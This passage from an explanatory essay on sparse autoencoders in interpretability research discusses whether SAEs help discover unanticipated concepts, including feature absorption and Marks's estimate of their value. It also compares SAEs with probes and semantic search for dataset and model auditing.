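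Peng and colleagues also argue that missed cases do less harm in discovery. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label data for it directly and stop using the latent. If the fraud latent led someone to think of fraud, its failure to fire on phishing would no longer matter. But labeling can't recover a concept that never came up. If absorption had split fraud among many specific latents, a researcher might find phishing and fake invoices without noticing that both are fraud.

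The distinction between known and unknown concepts isn't absolute. Rakuten knew which kinds of personal data it wanted to find, and SAE latents still helped. Peng and colleagues accept such exceptions. They also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case success at discovering unknown concepts would not justify more SAE research. Monitoring for fraud or deception involves known concepts.

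Marks disagrees with the distinction for another reason, and estimates that unanticipated problems account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. Marks thinks more of the value comes from known concepts that people can't isolate with labelled data. For example, a model's answers might depend on its estimate of what is correct or on its estimate of what a person believes is correct. If the two always agree in the training data, no label can distinguish them, and neither can a probe trained on those labels. An SAE might have separate latents for the two, which a person could then tell apart. A participant in the discussion with Marks doubted that this labelling problem would be common in practice if people seriously tried to collect better data.

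It also isn't clear that discovery requires SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find wrong labels and accidental patterns in datasets, but could get similar results with ordinary probes. In a follow-up post, they describe the SAE approach as considerably easier in practice because tools for browsing latents already exist. Marks reports that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, was also a good alternative to SAEs in a model-auditing exercise.
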